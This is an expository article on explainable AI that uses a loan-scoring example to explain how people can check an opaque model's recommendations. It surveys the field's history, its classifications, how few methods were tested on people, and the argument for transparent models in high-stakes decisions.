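# Explainable AI and whether people can verify the decisions a model suggests

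## Opaque models and what it means to check their advice

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build, use or oversee them. It exists because many of the most accurate models are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the models get from one to the other. Researchers in the field work on both transparent models, whose workings a person can read, and post-hoc explanations, which are generated in a separate step after training for models that remain unreadable.

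Opaque models now advise people on lending, hiring, medical treatment and criminal justice, and a person often still has to decide whether to act on the advice. That person needs a way to verify whether a particular recommendation is correct, and an explanation may or may not provide one.

### From features to a recommendation

A loan officer's software might display "refuse, likely to default" beside an application. This advice comes from a model trained on past loans. For each past borrower, the bank has a row of features (income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments) and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. Training is a search for the numerical settings, called weights, that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to those outcomes. The trained model estimates the probability that an applicant with features X will default, written as P(y = 1 | X) in *Fighting Sampling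 Bias*, a study of credit scoring (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024). The software advises refusal when this probability is above a chosen cutoff.

In the simplest kind of model, each feature has one weight. The model adds the weighted features to a starting value to get a score z, then converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose training has produced a starting value of −3 and weights of 0.8 for each missed payment, 3 for the ratio of debt to yearly income, and −0.1 for each year in the job. The officer can work out on paper that an applicant with two missed payments, debts of half a year's income and one year in the job scores −3 + 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.1 = 0, which gives a default probability of 50 percent.

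A neural network also uses weighted sums, but arranges them in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The first layer's outputs each combine several features, so none of them represents missed payments alone. Later layers combine these outputs further, so the effect of one missed payment depends on everything else in the application. The largest networks have billions of weights. Their developers can print every weight, and the arithmetic is simple, but reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader would still not know how the network evaluates borrowers.

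Credit scoring rarely needs a model that large. Kozodoi and colleagues used a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and even they fitted a simpler linear model to its predictions to see the effect of flawed training data on the tree-based model.

### Why people cannot follow a model

A model can be opaque for reasons other than its size. A vendor may keep it secret to protect its business, a problem that disclosure would solve. Or the reader may lack the training to follow a formula that any statistician finds easy, in which case the reader can be taught or a statistician hired. Complexity is harder to address, because a complex model remains opaque even to an expert with full access to it. A bank can face all three problems at once if it buys software with a secret model that even the vendor's engineers cannot follow, and the officer using it never studied statistics. Explainable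 AI mainly addresses complexity and, to some extent, the reader's lack of training, but it cannot make a vendor disclose its model.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper critical of the field, defines a black box relative to its audience. A model can be opaque to its developers because they cannot interpret its computation, to subject experts because they do not know its scientific basis, or to lay users because it does not make common sense to them. By this definition, the small scorecard above would be a black box to most applicants, though not to a statistician.

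### Three questions about one refusal

A loan officer who gets advice from a model can ask how the model reached it, whether it is right for this applicant, and whether the system is right often enough for the bank to use. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others, though people tend to combine them into "can I trust it?"

With the scorecard, the officer knows exactly how the model arrived at 50 percent. Suppose that one of the two missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. The model's arithmetic is still correct, but it used a false entry, and correcting that entry lowers the probability to about 31 percent. The scorecard helps the officer see which entries affect the result most and are therefore most worth checking, but only the payment records can show that the entry is false.

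Correct answers also do not reveal how a model works. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study in which Anders and colleagues examined two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Testing accuracy on those cases could not have distinguished the two models, but the difference would matter a great deal to an applicant or a court.

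A model's general reliability also doesn't show that its advice is right in a single case, though this is the inference people make most easily. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) constructed artificial data in which half of the cases were easy to classify and the other half had labels as random as coin tosses. The best model was right about 78 percent of the time, but that average combined near-certainty on the easy cases with guesswork on the rest, so a person in the ambiguous half could not rely on it.

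Ambiguous cases are not marked in real data. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose to find them by training many models of similar overall accuracy and counting how often the models disagree about one person. Their conflict ratio is the share of models on the minority side. If 150 of 200 models predict default and 50 predict repayment, the ratio is 0.25. At the maximum of 0.5, the models split evenly, and the bank's choice of model has in effect decided the application. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the bank may find it harder to justify using the one that refused it.

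How much disagreement turns up between models depends on how one looks for it. In the artificial data, 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample behaved alike even where the labels were random, so their agreement meant little. As few as 200 models, each trained on a different random redraw of the sample, came much closer to the truth. However, the experiments counted any model within ten percentage points of the best as having "similar accuracy", a loose standard that probably inflates the conflict. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies predictions of reoffending, finds that the number of comparably good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. Even low conflict does not prove that a prediction is correct, because models trained and run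 on the same records would all count a stranger's missed payment that was recorded there by mistake.

Even the system's general reliability is hard to establish, because a bank sees repayment only from people it has lent to. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on previously accepted borrowers suggested that about 1.4 percent of the applicants the model accepted would default. The default rate was about 21 percent when the model accepted applicants from the whole population. The gap was much smaller in real microloan data from a lender that had approved some loans at random and so could observe their outcomes. Ignoring refused applicants put the estimate off by roughly 3.6 percentage points, and the researchers' correction reduced the error to 1.3 points.

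The same gap in the data makes it hard for the officer to learn whether the model's advice was wrong. Reliance means acting on a model's recommendation. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An officer who wrongly approves a loan will eventually see the default, but one who accepts a wrong refusal will normally never find out, because the applicant gets no chance to repay. Even a known outcome is little evidence about the accuracy of a single estimate, since an applicant given a 50 percent risk of default may repay even if that estimate was correct.

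### When a correct prediction is not worth following

Suppose the officer could somehow establish that the model's estimate is accurate. Whether to refuse would still depend on what each kind of error costs. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate the expected profit on a loan as

profit = PD × A × (1 + i) × (1 − LGD) + (1 − PD) × A × (1 + i) − A

where PD is the probability of default, A the amount lent, i the interest rate, and LGD the share of the debt that the lender loses after a default. For US microloans they assume an average loan of 375 dollars and average interest of 17.33 percent. A repaid loan then earns 65 dollars and a total loss costs 375, so that one total loss wipes out the interest on nearly six good loans.

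At these averages, a lender who recovers nothing from defaulters breaks even at a default probability of 14.8 percent. Lending to an applicant with a 20 percent risk then brings an expected loss of about 23 dollars, so refusal makes sense. If the lender usually recovers half of what defaulters owe, the break-even point rises to 29.5 percent, and the same applicant brings an expected profit of about 21 dollars, even though the forecast and its accuracy have not changed. A lender who recovers more than about 85 percent of the debt makes a profit on this formula even when default is certain. The calculation leaves out the cost of chasing debts and what the applicant loses by being refused. An explanation of how the model arrived at 20 percent would include none of these amounts.

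### How the demand for explanation arose

People wanted computers to explain their advice well before the models became opaque. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program whose knowledge consists of if-then rules taken from specialists. One rule was that if an organism was round and a standard staining test was negative, it was *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8.

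The project first used explanation as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own retrospective, Edward Shortliffe added a command that showed the programming code for the rule behind the program's current question. His colleagues saw that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis later expanded the command into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

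*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician types WHY when prompted to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program displays the rule under consideration, the conditions already established, and how the answer will help determine the organism's category. Typing WHY again moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves back down to the evidence. For the staining test, the last item displayed is "You said so", followed by the number of the question the physician had answered earlier.

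These explanations described the real computation, because the rules on the screen had produced the advice. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) describes the limits he found when he tried to teach medical students with them. WHY meant only "Why do you want this information?" One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display that rule, but it had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program also tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, for no medical reason. So a physician could trace the advice completely and still have to look elsewhere to learn whether a rule was sound. Clancey adds that when physicians were asked to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could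 not do so either.

In a survey of 200 physicians cited in the retrospective, high-quality explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey did not measure whether explanations helped physicians catch bad advice. The retrospective's reasons for explanation include debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It includes the last two because physicians carry the moral and legal responsibility for acting and must sometimes be persuaded that a recommendation is appropriate. Explanations can also persuade physicians to accept a recommendation that is wrong.

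Rule-based systems were expensive to build and brittle in use. Machine learning overtook them, and after 2012, when a network with many layers made a breakthrough in image recognition, the most successful models were also among the hardest to interpret. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, issued a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which described the problem as partly "the result of AI's success". Its stated goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. An explanation that raised trust in good and bad advice alike would miss this goal, because the added trust in bad advice would not be appropriate.

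The intended user was in the loan officer's position. DARPA's example was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and must weed out its false alarms and decide which items deserve more work. In its call, DARPA asserted that effective explanations would greatly help with this. It planned to test that claim by measuring users' performance as well as the models' accuracy, and it allowed that explanations might make performance worse. It ranked the abilities it hoped for from most basic to most advanced, starting with explaining individual decisions, then explaining a model's overall strengths and weaknesses, and finally enabling users to identify and correct mistakes. DARPA conceded that correction was beyond most techniques of the time.

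Afroogh and colleagues date the start of explainable AI as a formal research field to this program. DARPA had asked for both readable models and explanations of unreadable ones, but according to Afroogh and colleagues, the program made post-hoc methods mainstream and left inherently interpretable models somewhat neglected.

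## What surveys of explainable AI cover and how much was tested on people

Research on explaining models grew quickly from 2017, the year after DARPA's call, and authors began writing surveys to organize it. By early 2021 there were so many surveys that two researchers published a survey of more than 50 of them. This literature is a good record of what researchers wanted explanations to do. Other researchers later counted how often anyone had tested the explanations on people.

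### What the surveys set out to do

The early surveys had different aims. Došilović, Brčić and Hlupić (2018) wrote a short introduction to explaining models trained on cases with known outcomes. Adadi and Berrada (2018) reviewed 381 papers to map the whole field. To help readers find a method for their own problem, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) sorts methods by whether they explain a whole model, explain one outcome, inspect some aspect of a model, or build a transparent model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) covers about 400 works. Its definition of explainable AI depends on the audience, since an explanation that is clear to a developer may mean nothing to a loan officer.

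*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) tried to bring this work into one scheme. It reviewed more than 70 surveys, discussed over 50 in detail, and merged terms that meant the same thing. For example, different authors might call a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs "model-agnostic", "pedagogical" or "black-box". The paper also distinguished three ways to evaluate an explanation: by calculation alone, by asking people to judge it, and by observing a person and a system together in the real task. Only the last could show whether the explanation improves the loan officer's decisions.

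The surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly kept the earlier classification and applied it to narrower questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers only methods that give each input feature a number for its share in the output. It compares the mathematical properties of these methods, formalizes the ways they fail, and ends with a checklist for reporting results. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) examines the fairness of the explanations rather than of the model's decisions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses the law as its standard and draws on 30 earlier surveys to list properties that explanations may need. Users also get more attention. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) sorts the ways of measuring explainability into six user-centered dimensions.

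### The shared classification

Most surveys place an explanation method by asking four questions about it.

| Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read the model itself? | Transparent, or explained post-hoc | The small credit scorecard is transparent. A neural network needs a separate explanation, such as a simpler model fitted to its outputs. |
| How much does the explanation cover? | One decision (local), or the whole model (global) | "Debt added most to this applicant's risk" is local. A curve of average predicted risk against debt, across all applicants, is global. |
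| Which models does the method work on? | One type (model-specific), or any (model-agnostic) | Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of a picture, needs the internal signals of an image network. SHAP, which scores features, needs only inputs and outputs. |
| What form does the explanation take? | Feature scores, rules, similar cases, pictures, text, or counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the output | "You earn 30,000 dollars; with 45,000 you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual. |

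These categories are harder to separate in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for models that analyze tissue images, treats the first three questions as independent, although most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Schwalbe and Finzel point out that a transparent model is always model-specific, because its readability comes from the type of model it is. A decision tree is a transparent model if the bank uses it to assess applicants, but a post-hoc explanation if the bank uses it to approximate a network that assesses them.

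Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, object to the split between local and global explanations. They argue that people usually explain a complex system by using particular cases to show how it works, and that an explanation of one case gives hints about the whole system.

The classification has a more serious gap for the loan officer, because none of the four questions is about whether the advice is right. A refusal based on a stranger's missed payment could come with the same kind of explanation as one based on the applicant's own.

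### Disagreement over terms

Authors do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean, and some use them as synonyms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticize this and distinguish the two. They call interpretability "a passive characteristic of a model", the degree to which it makes sense to an observer, while explainability is active and covers whatever someone does to clarify the model. Yet their glossary in the same section defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms". A good post-hoc explanation could therefore make an opaque lending model interpretable by the second definition but not by the first.

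Others distinguish interpretability from explainability differently. Afroogh and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that developers and subject experts can understand directly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) associates interpretability with how a model made a decision and explainability with why. The division into transparent models and post-hoc explanations avoids most of this confusion, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as more widely accepted.

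The surveys also disagree about whether an explanation must be accurate, which matters more to anyone who relies on one. Guidotti and colleagues require an explanation to be "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues repeat this requirement in their glossary, but their own definition of explainable AI requires only "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". This definition doesn't mention accuracy, so a simplification that misdescribes the model might still meet it. Even the stricter definition requires accuracy only about the model, so an explanation could meet it when the model's decision is wrong.

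### What explanations are supposed to be for

Afroogh and colleagues follow DARPA in treating users' trust as the main purpose of explainable AI, but papers in the field have more varied aims. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine goals and the works that pursue each one. They cite one work for privacy, nine for trustworthiness, 14 for fairness and more than 100 for what they call informativeness, which usually means extracting information about a model's inner relations.

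Some of these purposes do not require anyone to check an individual decision. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that reveals this helps a developer fix the model, even if the classifier labeled that particular picture correctly. They also give an example of unfairness, a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It had no field for ethnicity, but inferred it from surnames and places of birth and lowered some applicants' chances of an interview. Showing which inputs a program uses could expose such a pattern across many applicants.

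Compliance with the law is another common purpose. Guidotti and colleagues wrote just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and warned that its right to an explanation would remain a "dead letter" without the technology to provide one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that the different audiences shared two goals, complying with regulation and understanding the model.

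None of the nine goals is verifying a single recommendation, though informativeness comes closest. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that the model solves a different problem from the one its user faces, and that the user needs information to relate the two. They define trustworthiness as confidence that the model will act as intended, which concerns its general reliability. Schwalbe and Finzel use "verifiability" to mean checking that a system has properties such as fairness, safety and security. Paterakis and colleagues summarize Adadi and Berrada's four motives as justification, control, improvement and discovery. Justifying a decision is different from verifying it, because one can also give reasons for a wrong decision.

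In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between three large US credit bureaus. They conclude that the scoring systems either have different undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. If each bureau explained its score completely and accurately, a lender could see why the three disagreed and might notice that one had used a false record. But if all the records were correct, the lender would still need evidence about repayment to know which score to believe.

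The usual measurements also don't detect this problem. Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as how well a simpler model imitates a black box, and researchers calculate it by treating the black box's outputs as the correct answers. A simpler model that copied every decision, including the bank's mistaken refusals, would therefore get a perfect score.

### How many papers included a test on people

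Guidotti and colleagues noted in 2018 that none of the studies they reviewed reported real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Researchers used the explanation's size as a substitute, counting the rules in a list or the levels in a decision tree.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made the largest count so far of human testing in explainable AI papers, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched the Scopus database for papers and preprints on explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI and found 18,254. Searching these for terms that suggest human evaluation, such as "user feedback" or "human experiment", left 253. Three people then checked whether each paper's method had been tested on humans. They set aside 16 papers as off topic and found a human study in 128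 of the other 237, which is 54 percent of those papers and 0.7 percent of the original 18,254.

In the 109 papers without a human study, the authors often had a reason for leaving one out. Some called their method explainable by design and saw no need for a test, while others compared their method's output with labels that people had produced earlier.

The figure of 0.7 percent is almost certainly too low. The second search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". Because "study" and "participants" were not on the list, the search would miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study with 40 participants". It would also miss a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. The first search was too broad, since it included papers that didn't need a human test, such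 as those that use explanations to discover scientific principles that specialists can check directly. Suh and colleagues left out workshop papers, reviews and work in other languages. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent.

Smaller counts suggest that the error could be larger, at least for some parts of the field. Suh and colleagues cite three such counts, by Miller and colleagues, Wells and Bednarz, and Nauta and colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues made a fourth while collecting systems for their own analysis.

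| Who counted | Papers examined | Papers with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop | None |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | 8 (32%) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading conferences | About 1 in 5 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 165 on explainable AI systems | 11 (7%) |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search | 128 found (0.7%) |

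The percentages vary widely, partly because the surveys sampled different kinds of papers. A leading conference may demand more evidence than a journal that publishes routine applications of a standard method. Even the survey with the highest percentage found no test on people in about two thirds of its papers. Nauta and colleagues also found that one paper in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing.

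Many of the tests were weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many studies recruited students to test systems intended for doctors, pilots or security experts, and some had just two or three specialists. Participants often had to say whether they found a method explainable, or choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. These answers measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems. To measure whether explanations help people verify recommendations, researchers have to include wrong ones and record whether people reject them.

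### What the explanations offered to users

Hoffman and colleagues built a seven-level scale for rating the explanations that AI systems provide, based on discussions with developers in DARPA's program. Explanations at higher levels give users more help in working out for themselves how a system behaves and when it fails. From the 165 reports, they kept the 33 that contained machine-generated explanations and scored the 34 systems described in them. Each system received the highest level that any part of its explanation reached.

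| Level | What the user receives | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The features the system looked at | 9 |
| 2 | Examples of cases it got right | 3 |
| 3 | Examples of cases it got wrong | 2 |
| 4 | The rules or reasoning behind a decision | 6 |
| 5 | The reasons for its mistakes | 0 |
| 6 | A way to explore how changes would alter the output | 12 |
| 7 | A way to correct the system, which then adapts | 2 |

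The totals here come from the scores the article lists for each system. By this count, 14 systems are at the top two levels, although the article's conclusion gives 11. The scoring required a good deal of judgment. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems, and the team revised its definitions and discussed the remaining cases until everyone agreed.

An explanation at a high level is not necessarily useful for verification. The counterfactual about the applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars comes from a system at level 6. From it, the loan officer learns what would have changed the model's output, but not whether people who earn 30,000 dollars repay such loans. A level 5 explanation, which covers why a system makes mistakes, would probably help the officer more. Only one system, for analyzing self-driving vehicles, offered this kind of explanation, and it counted toward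 level 6 because users could also change the inputs.

Afroogh and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that most explanations are shallow, and credit it with finding that interactive adaptation, level 7, contributes most to users' understanding. The first claim is too strong, since as many systems reached the top two levels as stayed at the bottom three. The second is an assumption that Hoffman and colleagues made when they put interactive adaptation at the top of their scale. They did not measure anyone's understanding, and left it to future experiments to test whether higher levels produce better understanding. They concluded that "progress is being made", although many displays remained cryptic to everyone except their designers.

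### The call to change direction and the replies to it

Afroogh and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that the field's problems are too deep for reform, listing four symptoms and nine root causes. In their reading of the evidence, explanations increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, help developers more than the end users they were meant for, can overload or mislead people, and fail those with the least technical knowledge.

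One root cause is a conflict between accuracy and simplicity. An explanation simple enough for most users leaves out or distorts what a large network does. Another cause is that users mistake facts about the model for facts about the world. If an explanation lists age as important to a loan refusal, a loan officer may conclude that age affects repayment. But age may have no relation to default, and the model may use it only to remove age-related variation from another feature that does predict default.

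The paper also makes a logical argument against explaining one model with another. If the second model matches the original completely, the original was never opaque and needed no explanation. If the match is incomplete, a third model has to explain how the first two are related, and so on without end. The first half of this argument is reasonable, but the second assumes that a partial explanation is worthless until something else explains what it leaves out. People don't use partial descriptions that way. Drivers can use a road map that omits most of the landscape without needing another map to explain the omissions. Hoffman and colleagues accept that any account of a complex model must leave things out, and they think the important questions are what it explains and to whom.

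Defenders of the field can also point out that Afroogh and colleagues criticize only post-hoc explanations of complex models, when those explanations are meant to win users' trust. Afroogh and colleagues exempt transparent models and accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, which covers a good part of the work in the surveys. Few methods have been tested on people, but an untested method has not been shown to fail, and Suh and colleagues urge more testing. Still, this defense cannot justify giving untested explanations to people who make important decisions, which Suh and colleagues compare to selling a drug without clinical trials.

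Paterakis and colleagues argue that researchers explain too little of the process. Most methods explain a model's output, but a decision-maker may also need to know where the data came from, how analysts set up the model and how well it performs. Their proposal, Holistic Explainable AI, covers all of these stages and includes a bank of 112 questions that different users might ask. This could help the loan officer with the stranger's missed payment. Feature scores would show only that missed payments raised the risk, but a record of where each entry came from could lead the officer to the mistake.

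Paterakis and colleagues want a language model to put this information into words suited to each user. That adds another step where errors can occur. In a study of news checking that Afroogh and colleagues cite, 25 percent of the explanations written by GPT-4, which is much older than today's models, gave incorrect reasons for correct labels.

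## Transparent models and what reading them achieves

People can read a transparent model directly, so it needs no separate explanation that might give the wrong reasons. But "reading" can mean several things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three levels of transparency, and a model can reach one without reaching the others.

A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning people can understand. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for example because they can prove that training will always reach one particular solution.

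### Why size matters more than type

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a model that reaches all three levels. It is a scoring rule for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. The rule has five lines, each worth plus or minus one point. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. A score of 2 means a risk of 73.1 percent. The algorithm that produced the rule looks for the whole-number points that best fit the data, with a penalty for every extra line.

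The table compares this rule with two much larger models of types that people often call interpretable. The tree is balanced and has 4,096 leaves.

| Level | Five-line scoring rule | Decision tree with 8,191 nodes | Linear model with 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Yes, within seconds | Not as a whole, but one prediction takes only 12 yes-or-no questions | No. At ten seconds per feature, one prediction takes almost 28 hours |
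| Decomposable | Yes | Yes, if the question at each node makes sense | Only if all 10,000 features make sense, and even then the weights can mislead |
| Algorithmically transparent | Yes | Partly. The usual procedures choose one split at a time and may miss the best tree | Yes. Under standard conditions, training has a single best solution |

Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, because a tree can grow very large while the path through it stays short. A loan officer using such a tree could trace one refusal through 12 answers, but could not tell from that path how the tree treats other applicants, or whether a slightly different answer to the third question would have led to approval.

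Each weight in the linear model also depends on which other features the model includes. This makes it an unreliable measure of how strongly a feature is connected to the outcome, though people like to read it that way. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

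Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later papers have often gone back to sorting models by type. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) list decision trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability, although they also use a tree's size as a proxy for its readability.

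Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't require this. If a vendor replaced the input names in a five-line scoring rule with "feature 17" and "feature 32", anyone could still do the sum, but nobody outside the company would know what the inputs meant.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

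A model with one weight per feature is easy to read but rigid. If it uses age, each additional year must change the score by the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no criminal justice or health care model for which that is appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off. A generalized additive model allows such curves while keeping the features separate:

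g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability of default when the only outcomes are default and repayment. β₀ is a starting value, x₁ to xₚ are the features, and each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions can be added. In the credit scorecard, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

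A reader can look at the graph of one feature and see what any value of it adds to the score. However, if the model uses only single-feature graphs, a given amount of debt has the same effect on the score at every income. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a version that also includes a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of features, which readers can view as heat maps. Training fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining error and keeps the best ones.

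They applied it to a problem from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Logistic regression, the kind of model behind the scorecard, had an AUC of 0.77.

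The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

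The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they could not find out which other similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma problem by changing one weight.

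Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the readable model roughly matched them.

Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term from the model or redraw its curve. The heart rate graph showed that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

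Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma rule, since those patients had received the same care and the rule predicted their survival correctly. Researchers found the rule by reading the model, and they recognized the danger because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. They could also study every term before any patient's treatment depended on the model. A doctor who sees one risk score during a shift has a different task and no time to study every term.

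### Rudin's case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her argument has several premises, and each needs its own support.

Her first premise, which Afroogh and colleagues share, is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model completely. An explanation that agrees with a model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and its reader doesn't know which cases those are. With a transparent model, people read the actual computation.

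Rudin also argues that decision-makers must be able to combine a model's output with what they know from elsewhere. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but many may not know that the tool leaves it out. If the model were transparent, they could see the omission.

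Opaque models can also require so much data entry that mistakes are almost inevitable. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people enter one item in a hundred incorrectly, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. But this risk depends more on the number of inputs than on opacity, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

The argument depends most on the premise that transparent models can be as accurate as opaque ones. If an opaque model made far fewer mistakes, a hospital that rejected it for being unreadable would lose some patients it could have saved. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must necessarily be traded for interpretability, particularly for structured data with meaningful features.

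Her remaining premise concerns cost. A good short model is hard to find, because an algorithm has to search an enormous number of candidates for the one that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

If λ is 0.01 and size means the number of rules, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches take computing time and expert work, but Rudin considers a flawed model in a court or hospital worse.

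She derives two possible policies from these premises. The stricter one would bar organizations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate transparent alternatives are.

### Whether accuracy suffers

In her best-known example, Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm learned using data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The two models had similar error rates. But Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. So the comparison is good evidence that courts do not need a secret model, but weak evidence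 about whether machine learning benefits from complexity.

Credit scoring provides a better test. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict default and then explain it. Rudin found no difference in performance between transparent and opaque models on these data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents a single decision tree that is 72.3 percent accurate, matching the opaque models. A loan officer could read this tree, but more than a quarter of its predictions would still be wrong.

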